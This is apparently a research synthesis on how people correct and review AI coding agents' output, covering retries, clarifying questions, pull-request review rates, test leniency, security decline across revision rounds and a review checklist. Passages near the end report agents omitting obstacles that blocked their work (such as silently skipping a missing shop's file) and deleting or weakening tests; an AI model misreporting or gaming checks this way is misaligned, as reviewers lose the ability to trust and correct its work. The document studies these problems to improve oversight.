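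| New attempts fail even with the facts and the method spelled out | Another model | A minute or two |
| Each revision repairs one part and breaks another | Smaller tasks, each with its own check | Enough to divide the job and write the checks |
| No option has a chance above its own c/H, or typing the fix is quicker than explaining it | Handover | H |

When several options look promising, it makes sense to start with the one that has the highest chance of success per minute. If option A takes cA minutes and works with probability pA, and likewise for B, then trying A first takes cA + (1 − pA)cB minutes on average, and trying B first takes cB + (1 − pB)cA. A should therefore come first if pA/cA is greater than pB/cB. For example, a fresh start that takes one minute to launch and works 10% of the time should come before a 15-minute comment that works 22% of the time. This assumes that trying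 one option doesn't change the other's chances.

Fresh starts helped several small models in Adnan and Kuhn's experiment, and they take so little effort that they are worth trying even when the cause is unclear. Making several independent attempts takes little human time only if a program checks them. At GDPval's review times, reading four drafts would take 436 minutes, longer than doing the job by hand.

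Switching to another model is most useful when the first one lacks an ability the task needs, because models often fail on different cases. The second model need not be more expensive if the checks are good. In Chauhan's study, an open-weight model with scanner feedback and up to two retries outperformed the strongest commercial model without that feedback, at a twelfth of the cost per verified fix.

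A missing fact can matter more than the choice of model. When Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed information from real software issues in *Asking What Matters*, one coding agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. Missing error messages seemed to lower success the most, followed by missing guidance on how to implement the fix, but the estimates overlap too much for a firm ranking. GPT-5 also did worse on GDPval tasks when Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length.

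The fact also has to arrive in time. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave agents a missing piece of information at different points in their work. When it concerned the goal, such as what the user wanted produced, agents solved 78% of tasks if they received it 10% of the way through, 50% if they were 30% of the way through, and 39% if they were 70% of the way through. Agents that never received it solved 40%. (A task counted as solved if at least one of three runs succeeded.) Facts about which data to use lost their value more gradually, but by the halfway point they raised success only from 33% to 36%. Some of these groups contained very few tasks, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Still, if a misunderstanding about the goal is discovered late, restarting with a corrected request is probably better than adding the correction to the current run.

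Less evidence supports splitting a task, but arithmetic shows why it can help. If a job has four parts and the model gets each one right 80% of the time, it gets all four right in only 41% of attempts. Redoing the whole job until everything is right takes an average of about ten attempts at individual parts, while redoing only the failed parts takes five. Models also won more often on GDPval's shorter tasks, especially those under two hours. The saving disappears if nobody can check the parts separately or if the parts don't fit together.

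### Agents that ask for help

An agent can also prevent a correction by asking for a missing fact before it guesses. On a two-hour job, a question that takes two minutes to answer is worth asking if it raises the chance of success by more than 1.7 percentage points. Many questions don't raise it by even that much.

In one of their experiments, Vijayvargiya and colleagues let a model question a simulated user before an agent started work. GPT-5 asked an average of 5.1 questions per issue. A much smaller model, trained to ask only for relevant facts that a user could plausibly know, asked 3.0. The agent solved about 37% of the issues in both cases. Asking more questions often left the success rate unchanged or lowered it, partly because irrelevant answers cluttered the request.

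*Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a Microsoft system whose agents browse the web and can turn to their user when they get stuck. With GPT-4o, it completed 30.3% of 162 tasks from GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants. The team then added simulated users:

| Simulated user | Tasks completed | Tasks in which the agent asked for help | Requests in each of those tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3% | – | – |
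| A stronger model, o4-mini | 42.6% | 4.3% | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o with a human-written plan for the task | 51.9% | 10% | 1.1 |

A better-informed simulated user raised success more than a cleverer one did. The gain was almost 22 percentage points, but requests for help came in only 10% of tasks, so they could account for at most about ten points of it. The simulated users also commented on the agent's plan before it started and supplied an answer if it ended without one. The better-informed user supplied an answer in 18% of tasks.

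Deciding when to ask is a separate skill from doing the task. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) withheld three to five essential pieces of information from each of 300 programming and database tasks. Agents could ask a simulated colleague, who answered only questions about the missing information. With all the information, four leading models of spring 2026 solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks and 67% to 85% of the programming tasks. When they had to decide what to ask, they solved 5% to 39% of the database tasks and 1% to 9% of the programming tasks.

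The models failed in different ways. On the database tasks, GPT-5.4 asked questions about only 23% of the gaps. Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61% of them, but nearly half of its questions were irrelevant. *Morae* (2025), an agent that operates websites and pauses for its user's choices, has a similar problem. About 60% of its pauses matched human judgements of when to stop, and it paused at about 70% of the moments when it should have.

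Models have improved a lot since the spring. On the leaderboard for Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Muse Wonder 1.0 now scores 79.7%, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 77.3% and GPT-6 Astra scores 65.3%. These appear to be the percentages of tasks each model solved in at least one of three runs. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38.3% in the same table but 24% in the accompanying text, so a change in the test may explain some of the rise. The scores don't show how many questions the models needed.

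Better procedures for asking questions can help too. *Ask or Assume?* (2026) describes a system that asks few questions on simple tasks and more on complex ones. *CONTRA* (2026) found that methods like this one, which let the model decide whether to ask, often miss necessary questions. Its own method generates a wide range of possible questions, then filters out the unnecessary ones. With a limit of five questions, it gave the best balance between finding the gaps and avoiding pointless questions with all four models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5.

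Telling the agent to ask everything before it starts is risky because many gaps come to light only during the work. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database requests without access to the databases, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. Waiting for the agent to ask questions is also risky. In a separate test by Gulati and colleagues, GPT-5.2 asked a question in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. It is therefore safer to settle the goal before the first attempt and let the agent interrupt later about data and details.

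## How much human attention review takes and what gets past it

In most of the experiments so far, researchers decided in advance who would check an artefact and for how many rounds. In everyday work, developers choose whether to read every line an agent writes, skim it or accept it unread. The best public record of these choices comes from pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. The project's maintainers look at each one on a site such as GitHub, then merge or close it.

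### What happened to 364 merged pull requests

In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) studied pull requests that five coding agents opened in popular open-source projects. They excluded the ones without human comments, leaving 9,799, and then read 364 merged and 353 rejected ones by hand.

Maintainers accepted 79.1% of the merged pull requests without any visible correction. In 7.7%, a reviewer commented and the agent revised its code. In another 7.7%, the reviewer edited the code directly. The remaining 5.5% had too little evidence to classify. The corrections mostly dealt with missing tests, the setup of automatic checks and the project's conventions, and less often with whether the code worked.

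Correction rates differ widely between agents. OpenAI's Codex wrote 167 of the 364 pull requests, and reviewers visibly corrected only one of them. Excluding Codex raises the share with a correction from 15.4% to 28%. The table compares these results with merge rates from *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026), which covers 9,428 agent pull requests in Python projects up to November 2025.

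| Agent | Merged, Peralta and colleagues | Merged, Mazloomzadeh and colleagues | Merged ones that a reviewer visibly corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 71% | 90% | 1 of 167 |
| Cursor | 71% | 54% | 1 of 33 |
| Claude Code | 61% | 76% | 0 of 8 |
| GitHub Copilot | 59% | 69% | 29 of 49 |
| Devin | 54% | 38% | 25 of 107 |

Cursor did better than Copilot in one dataset and worse in the other, so these rates are a poor guide to which agent writes the best code. Peralta and colleagues think the differences arise partly because some projects have stricter checks and expect several revisions from everyone.

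Developers also use different agents in different ways. A developer who runs an agent on their own computer may correct it many times before opening a pull request, and those corrections leave no public trace. Given how often developers objected in Baumann and colleagues' session logs, the eight merged Claude Code pull requests with no visible correction probably had some before they were opened.

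### Why merged cases can't give a success rate per round

Agents revised 28 of the merged pull requests after a reviewer's comment. The per-round success rate also depends on how many pull requests received a comment but were never merged. Those 28 successes would be a rate of 80% if reviewers had commented on 35 pull requests in total, but only 10% if they had commented on 280.

Peralta and colleagues sorted the 353 rejected pull requests by reason for rejection but did not count the rounds of feedback each one received. A rejection also doesn't always mean that correction failed. Only 35.7% had a clear technical fault, while 31.2% were duplicates, had gone stale or had another process problem, and 33.1% had no visible reason for rejection.

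Maintainers merged 6,179 of the 9,799 pull requests. If 79.1% of the merged ones needed no visible correction, roughly half of all submissions were good enough the first time. To measure the rate for each round, a team would have to log every pull request that receives a comment, including the abandoned ones, and record what happened after each revision.

### How closely people look

Acceptance without correction doesn't mean anyone examined the code. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) looked at 33,596 agent pull requests and found that 61.4% had no review. Of those reviewed, 58.8% had reviews only from AI tools and 10.1% only from people. A person reviewed about 16% of all the pull requests.

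That figure reflects the projects as much as the agents. In projects with pull requests from both agents and humans, people reviewed 30% of the agents' and 31% of the humans'. But 26% of people's comments on agent pull requests were commands to an AI tool, such as an order to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% on human ones. The remaining comments range from detailed criticism to "thanks", so they are weak evidence of how carefully anyone read the code.

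Review may have become more common since. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of merged agent pull requests without human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the rate for human ones. However, for 40.1% of agent pull requests, the only person who looked was the developer who had run the agent, while for 21.5% of human pull requests, only the author looked. Whether agent code gets more or less independent review than human code depends on whether the developer who ran the agent counts as a reviewer. That developer knows best what the agent was supposed to do, but is likely to miss anything they forgot to ask for.

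Human-written code also needs correction. Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, compared 567 Claude Code pull requests from early 2025 with 567 that the same developers had written without it. Maintainers merged 83.8% of the Claude Code pull requests and 91.0% of the others. Among the merged pull requests, 54.9% of the Claude Code ones and 58.5% of the others went in without revision, and the revisions were of similar size. Nearly half of the revised Claude Code pull requests needed a bug fix.

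The 54.9% is well below the 79.1% that Peralta and colleagues found, partly because the studies counted different things. Watanabe and colleagues counted code changes made before the merge, while Peralta and colleagues looked for a reviewer's comment that led to a revision or for a reviewer's own edit.

Reviewers also know things about a project that aren't visible in the change. In one case, an agent wrote documentation for a data tool, and a reviewer pointed out that an existing function in another file was the more common way to do the job. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, found such references to existing code in 6.5% of 92,042 review comments on agent pull requests. The true share is probably higher, since the program used to detect these references misses many. They were more common in larger projects, and human pull requests showed a similar pattern.

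### What the laboratories report

The companies that build the agents have more complete records of their own use. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, its agents completed without human help an estimated 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35% over the same months, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate, so better models may not explain the whole rise.

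Success also varied with the type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed on 75% of those that involved complex code for running models. A team that relied on the average success rate of 46% for both would review the monitoring too much and the complex code too little.

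AI writes most of the production code at Google DeepMind, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's October 2026 report *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*. That figure includes guidance given while the agent was working, whereas the 15.4% of merged pull requests with a visible correction reflects only what happened after the agent submitted its code, so the two don't necessarily conflict. Most of the human work probably takes place before submission.

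Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude counts as leading a task if it completes most of it from a broad request under human supervision. The estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

None of these figures measures the time people spent on review. OpenAI reports how much agent work each researcher has to keep track of, and The Rundown AI gives the average as 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per researcher per day. A researcher who spent a full eight-hour day only reviewing would have about 84 minutes for each agent workday. Much of the agents' running time is waiting or repeated testing and needs no review, but nobody could read all the output as closely as they would read a colleague's.

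### Utah's schedule for reducing review

If people can't check everything, they need some way to decide when to check less. Utah is trying out a fixed schedule. On October 5, 2026, a state-approved pilot began that lets an AI system from the company Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review describes the schedule in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026):

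1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription.
2. Up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards.
3. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

Each stage provides evidence for the next, though perhaps less than it seems. If the physician would notice any error and finds none in the first 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%. At that rate, there is about a 5% chance of seeing no errors in 100 cases. After 500 cases without an error, the limit falls to 0.6%.

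The weekly sample is much weaker unless it is large. If 1% of prescriptions were wrong, a sample of 50 would include a wrong one only about 40% of the time. A sample of about 300 would have a 95% chance of including one. A sample can reveal a serious problem with the system, but it will miss most rare mistakes.

In the second stage, unlike the first, a physician reviews the prescription afterwards, and so can stop the treatment but can't prevent the patient from starting it. This is more acceptable for acne than for most conditions, and the system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

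A software team could use a similar schedule for a narrow type of change that is easy to undo, such as updating documentation. The team should start again from the first stage when the model changes, because the earlier cases were evidence about the old model, and return to full review if the sample contains a serious error. Changes that delete data or alter who has access to a system should still require prior approval, however good the record is.

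### Code that passes its tests but not a maintainer

Reviewers often rely on tests to save time. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measured how much the tests miss. Four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written fixes for issues in SWE-bench Verified, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The fixes came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each fix.

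METR estimates that about half of the models' fixes that passed the tests were not good enough to merge, even after adjusting for the maintainers' strictness. The maintainers accepted only 68% of 47 human fixes that the projects had already merged, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. For example, a model with 34% acceptance would score 50%. The models' adjusted acceptance rates were 24 percentage points lower than their test pass rates.

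The 68% is uncertain because it comes from only 47 fixes. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted score in the same example between 43% and 63%. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. But the gap is even larger without the adjustment, at 35 points, so the conclusion that tests are too lenient still holds.

Some rejected fixes had passed every test but didn't solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were too long or ignored the project's conventions. Reviewers accepted Claude Opus 4's fixes hardly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but more of Opus 4's failures involved only code quality. GPT-5 did worse on code quality than the Claude models.

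Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that the tests in a pull request may be too strict because they were written for one particular solution. METR checked 27 issues for this and found one where the tests had rejected a valid fix. In these projects, at least, tests let through bad code much more often than they block good code.

The agents had only one attempt and received no comments, so the result describes what a reviewer finds at the start of the first correction round. Many of the style problems would probably disappear after one comment or with better initial instructions. The fixes were also small, and reviewers can miss much more in a large change. The human versions changed about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in the earlier set of 18 tasks that METR's *Research Update* (2025) used to compare tests with manual review.

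### Security after several rounds

Security faults are especially easy to miss because insecure code often does everything the user asked for. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) started with ten short C and Java programs in which neither experts nor scanning tools had found any vulnerability. They asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to improve each program ten times in a row, each time from its latest version, with no human intervention between rounds.

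Critical vulnerabilities rose by 37.6% after five rounds. This increase must be relative to an early round, because the original programs had no known vulnerabilities. Programs averaged 2.1 vulnerabilities after the first round, 4.7 in rounds three to seven, and 6.2 in the last three rounds.

The total depended strongly on what the model was told to improve:

| Request | Vulnerabilities found over ten rounds | Critical ones |
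|---|---|---|
| Add features | 158 | 29 |
| Make it faster or use less memory | 124 | 37 |
| "Make it better" | 67 | 14 |
| Make it more secure | 38 | 7 |

In one case, GPT-4o was asked to make code faster and removed a bounds check, which stops a program from writing outside its own memory. In later rounds, it built more unsafe code on that change. The model introduced faults even when asked to improve security, often in encryption, where it replaced standard functions with its own or used outdated methods.

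This experiment is weak evidence about ordinary correction rounds, because nobody reported a fault, no test or scanner gave feedback, and the model had to change something every time. Programs with more features also have more places for faults. Shukla and colleagues' conclusion that people must review the code between rounds is plausible, but they did not test human review. They do show that a model can make secure code steadily less secure when no step in the process checks for security.

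A larger benchmark, presented in *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation* (Rawal, Chiang and colleagues, 2025), turned 792 programming tasks into three-message conversations that ended with the same goal as the original request. In some, the user built up the function in steps. In others, the user changed their mind or asked for the code to be reorganised. Tests checked the final program for correctness and security.

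The share of correct and secure programs fell by 20% to 27% relative to a single request. Tests of correctness alone would catch much of this drop, since many of the failing programs didn't work. The share of working programs that were insecure matters more to a reviewer. The last column below gives that share for two of the 32 models, calculated from the published results.

| Model and type of conversation | Correct and secure | Correct but insecure | Insecure share of the correct programs |
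|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, single request | 51.9% | 12.7% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4, built up in steps | 30.8% | 14.7% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4, user changes their mind | 41.7% | 13.5% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4, reorganised code | 47.7% | 11.1% | 19% |
| GPT-5, single request | 51.4% | 10.9% | 17% |
| GPT-5, built up in steps | 34.9% | 11.9% | 25% |
| GPT-5, user changes their mind | 40.0% | 14.1% | 26% |
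| GPT-5, reorganised code | 44.3% | 10.5% | 19% |

About a third of the programs that Claude Opus 4 built up in steps and that passed the correctness tests were insecure, so a team relying on those tests alone would accept them. Reorganising the code made little difference to this share. The scores for programs built up in steps may be somewhat too low, because Rawal and colleagues joined the code from all three messages before testing it, which could itself cause failures.

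Coding agents did not solve the problem. GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex wrote correct and secure programs 50.1% of the time with a single request, but 36.2% of the time on average in the conversations. Models also did worse when they wrote only the changed lines than when they rewrote the whole program, although the changed lines are what a reviewer of a pull request normally reads. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. A security scan of the final version takes little effort and is still worth running, as it was for the cloud templates that deployed without trouble but failed security checks.

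### Obstacles that the agent leaves out

A reviewer can find a fault in the code by reading it, but noticing something the agent didn't do is much harder. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reports that its new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

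Suppose someone asks an agent to combine sales figures from 12 shops, and the file for one shop is missing. The agent adds up the other 11 and reports that the summary is ready. The code is correct, the tests pass and the total looks plausible, so nobody reviewing the work knows to comment on the missing shop.

OpenAI says that extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce these omissions. A reviewer can also ask the agent to list everything it skipped, failed to open or replaced with an assumption. The agent may leave things out of that list too, so it's worth checking the list against the log of failed commands, which a script can extract. Misreported work was a common complaint in Tang and colleagues' sessions, and those complaints covered only the cases a developer noticed.

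### Tired reviewers and AI critics

People may also check less carefully as they get used to an agent. Agarwal and colleagues cite a study by Yu and colleagues in which the same reviewers approved more agent pull requests over time and commented on fewer. This seems to conflict with Agarwal and colleagues' own finding that fewer agent pull requests go without human review. Both could be true if people review more pull requests but check each one less thoroughly.

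Reviewers may also comment less for good reason, because the agent has improved or they have learned which of its changes are safe, so fewer comments don't prove fatigue. The developers' posts and articles that Agarwal and colleagues analysed contain many worries about overload and burnout, but they are opinions and overrepresent people with strong views.

Older research on human code supports the concern about overload. One study that Farrag reviews linked reviewers' workload to the quality of their reviews, and another in the same review found that a smaller share of comments were useful when a change touched more files. Limiting the size of an agent's pull requests therefore makes sense, even if that means more of them.

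A better agent can make the final result worse if reviewers relax too much. Suppose 20 of every 100 changes are faulty and reviewers catch 80% of those, so four get through. If a better agent halves the number of faulty changes to ten but reviewers catch only half of them, five get through. A team can check for this by occasionally adding a known fault to a change in a test copy of the project and recording whether the reviewer finds it.

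AI critics, models that comment on code for a reviewer, can reduce how much a person has to read. In the study by Duma and colleagues, over half of the reviewed agent pull requests had reviews only from AI tools. The evidence on their value is mixed. In research that Duma and colleagues summarise, AI comments led to changes more often when they included a concrete code suggestion. But some studies found that AI reviewers produced more comments without making reviews faster, and developers had to spend effort checking the suggestions. Farrag cites a finding that AI comments led to changes less often than human ones.

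Whether a critic helps depends on how the person would otherwise review the changes. If ten of 100 changes are faulty and a critic flags seven of those ten along with 18 sound ones, someone who reads only the flagged changes has 25 to read and can find at most seven faults. That is better than skimming all 100 and finding five, but worse than reading all 100 carefully and finding nine.

The critic may also make some of the same mistakes as the agent, since the models in Li and colleagues' study often left another agent's faults in place. A critic should therefore have something the agent lacked, such as the original request, the project's security rules or a separate set of tests. Using the critic to decide what a person reads first is also safer than letting it approve changes alone.

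### How much review is enough

The best argument for less review is that people's attention is scarce and agents' merged code has held up well. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests with the same number of human ones and found that the agents' introduced bugs no more often, and sometimes less often. Many review comments also concern conventions that an automatic formatter or checker could enforce. Reviewers are inconsistent too, since the maintainers rejected a third of the fixes their own projects had already merged.

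But merged code has already passed the project's checks, so its quality can't show that those checks are unnecessary. The METR result is better evidence, because the maintainers judged fixes before anyone had filtered them by hand, and about half weren't ready. The security results also show that ordinary tests miss faults that can do serious damage.

The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes a field report on eight cases in which OpenAI and academic partners used agents to update scientific programs. The agents could update the programs and make them faster, but much of the work shifted from writing code to checking the results.

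More review isn't worthwhile everywhere. Suppose a review takes r minutes, a change that has passed the automatic checks is faulty with chance q, the reviewer catches a fault with chance d, and a missed fault later costs L minutes of work. The review saves time on average if

r < q × d × L

If there is a 10% chance of a fault and the reviewer catches 60% of faults, a 15-minute review saves time on average only when a missed fault would waste more than 250 minutes. A wrong label in an internal report rarely wastes that much time, but dealing with a leaked customer database takes far longer. The formula treats all harm as lost time, so it shouldn't be used to decide cases in which someone could get hurt.

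How easily a mistake can be undone also matters. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results on October 6, 2026, withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, and revised 14 others. Correcting the work after release was tolerable because nobody had to reverse a payment or restore deleted records.

Most teams should therefore review fewer of the changes that are easy to test and undo, and use the time saved to review changes that affect access, money, personal data or safety. They should still fully review a small random sample of the easy changes, because otherwise nobody would notice if the automatic checks stopped working.

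### A checklist before accepting an artefact

This checklist is for code, but most of it also applies to configurations. A script can check the first, second and sixth items before a person starts reading.

1. Do all the tests that passed before the change still pass on the final version? Earlier results don't count, because the last revision may have broken something.
2. Did the agent delete, skip or weaken any test, or change files that the task didn't require? If so, it should explain why or undo the change.
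3. Does the result match the original request and every later change to it? The reviewer should try at least one realistic example that isn't in the tests, and work out the expected answer before running it.
4. Does the project already have code that does this job? Someone who knows the project can often answer in a minute.
5. Did any revision remove or bypass a check on input, permissions or memory? It helps to compare the final version with the original, because a comparison with the previous round shows only the latest step.
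6. Does a security scan of the final version report anything that a scan of the original didn't?
7. What did the agent skip, fail to open or assume? The answer should agree with its log of failed commands.
8. If the change turns out to be wrong, how will anyone notice, and who can undo it? If there is no good answer, a second person should approve the change before it goes live.
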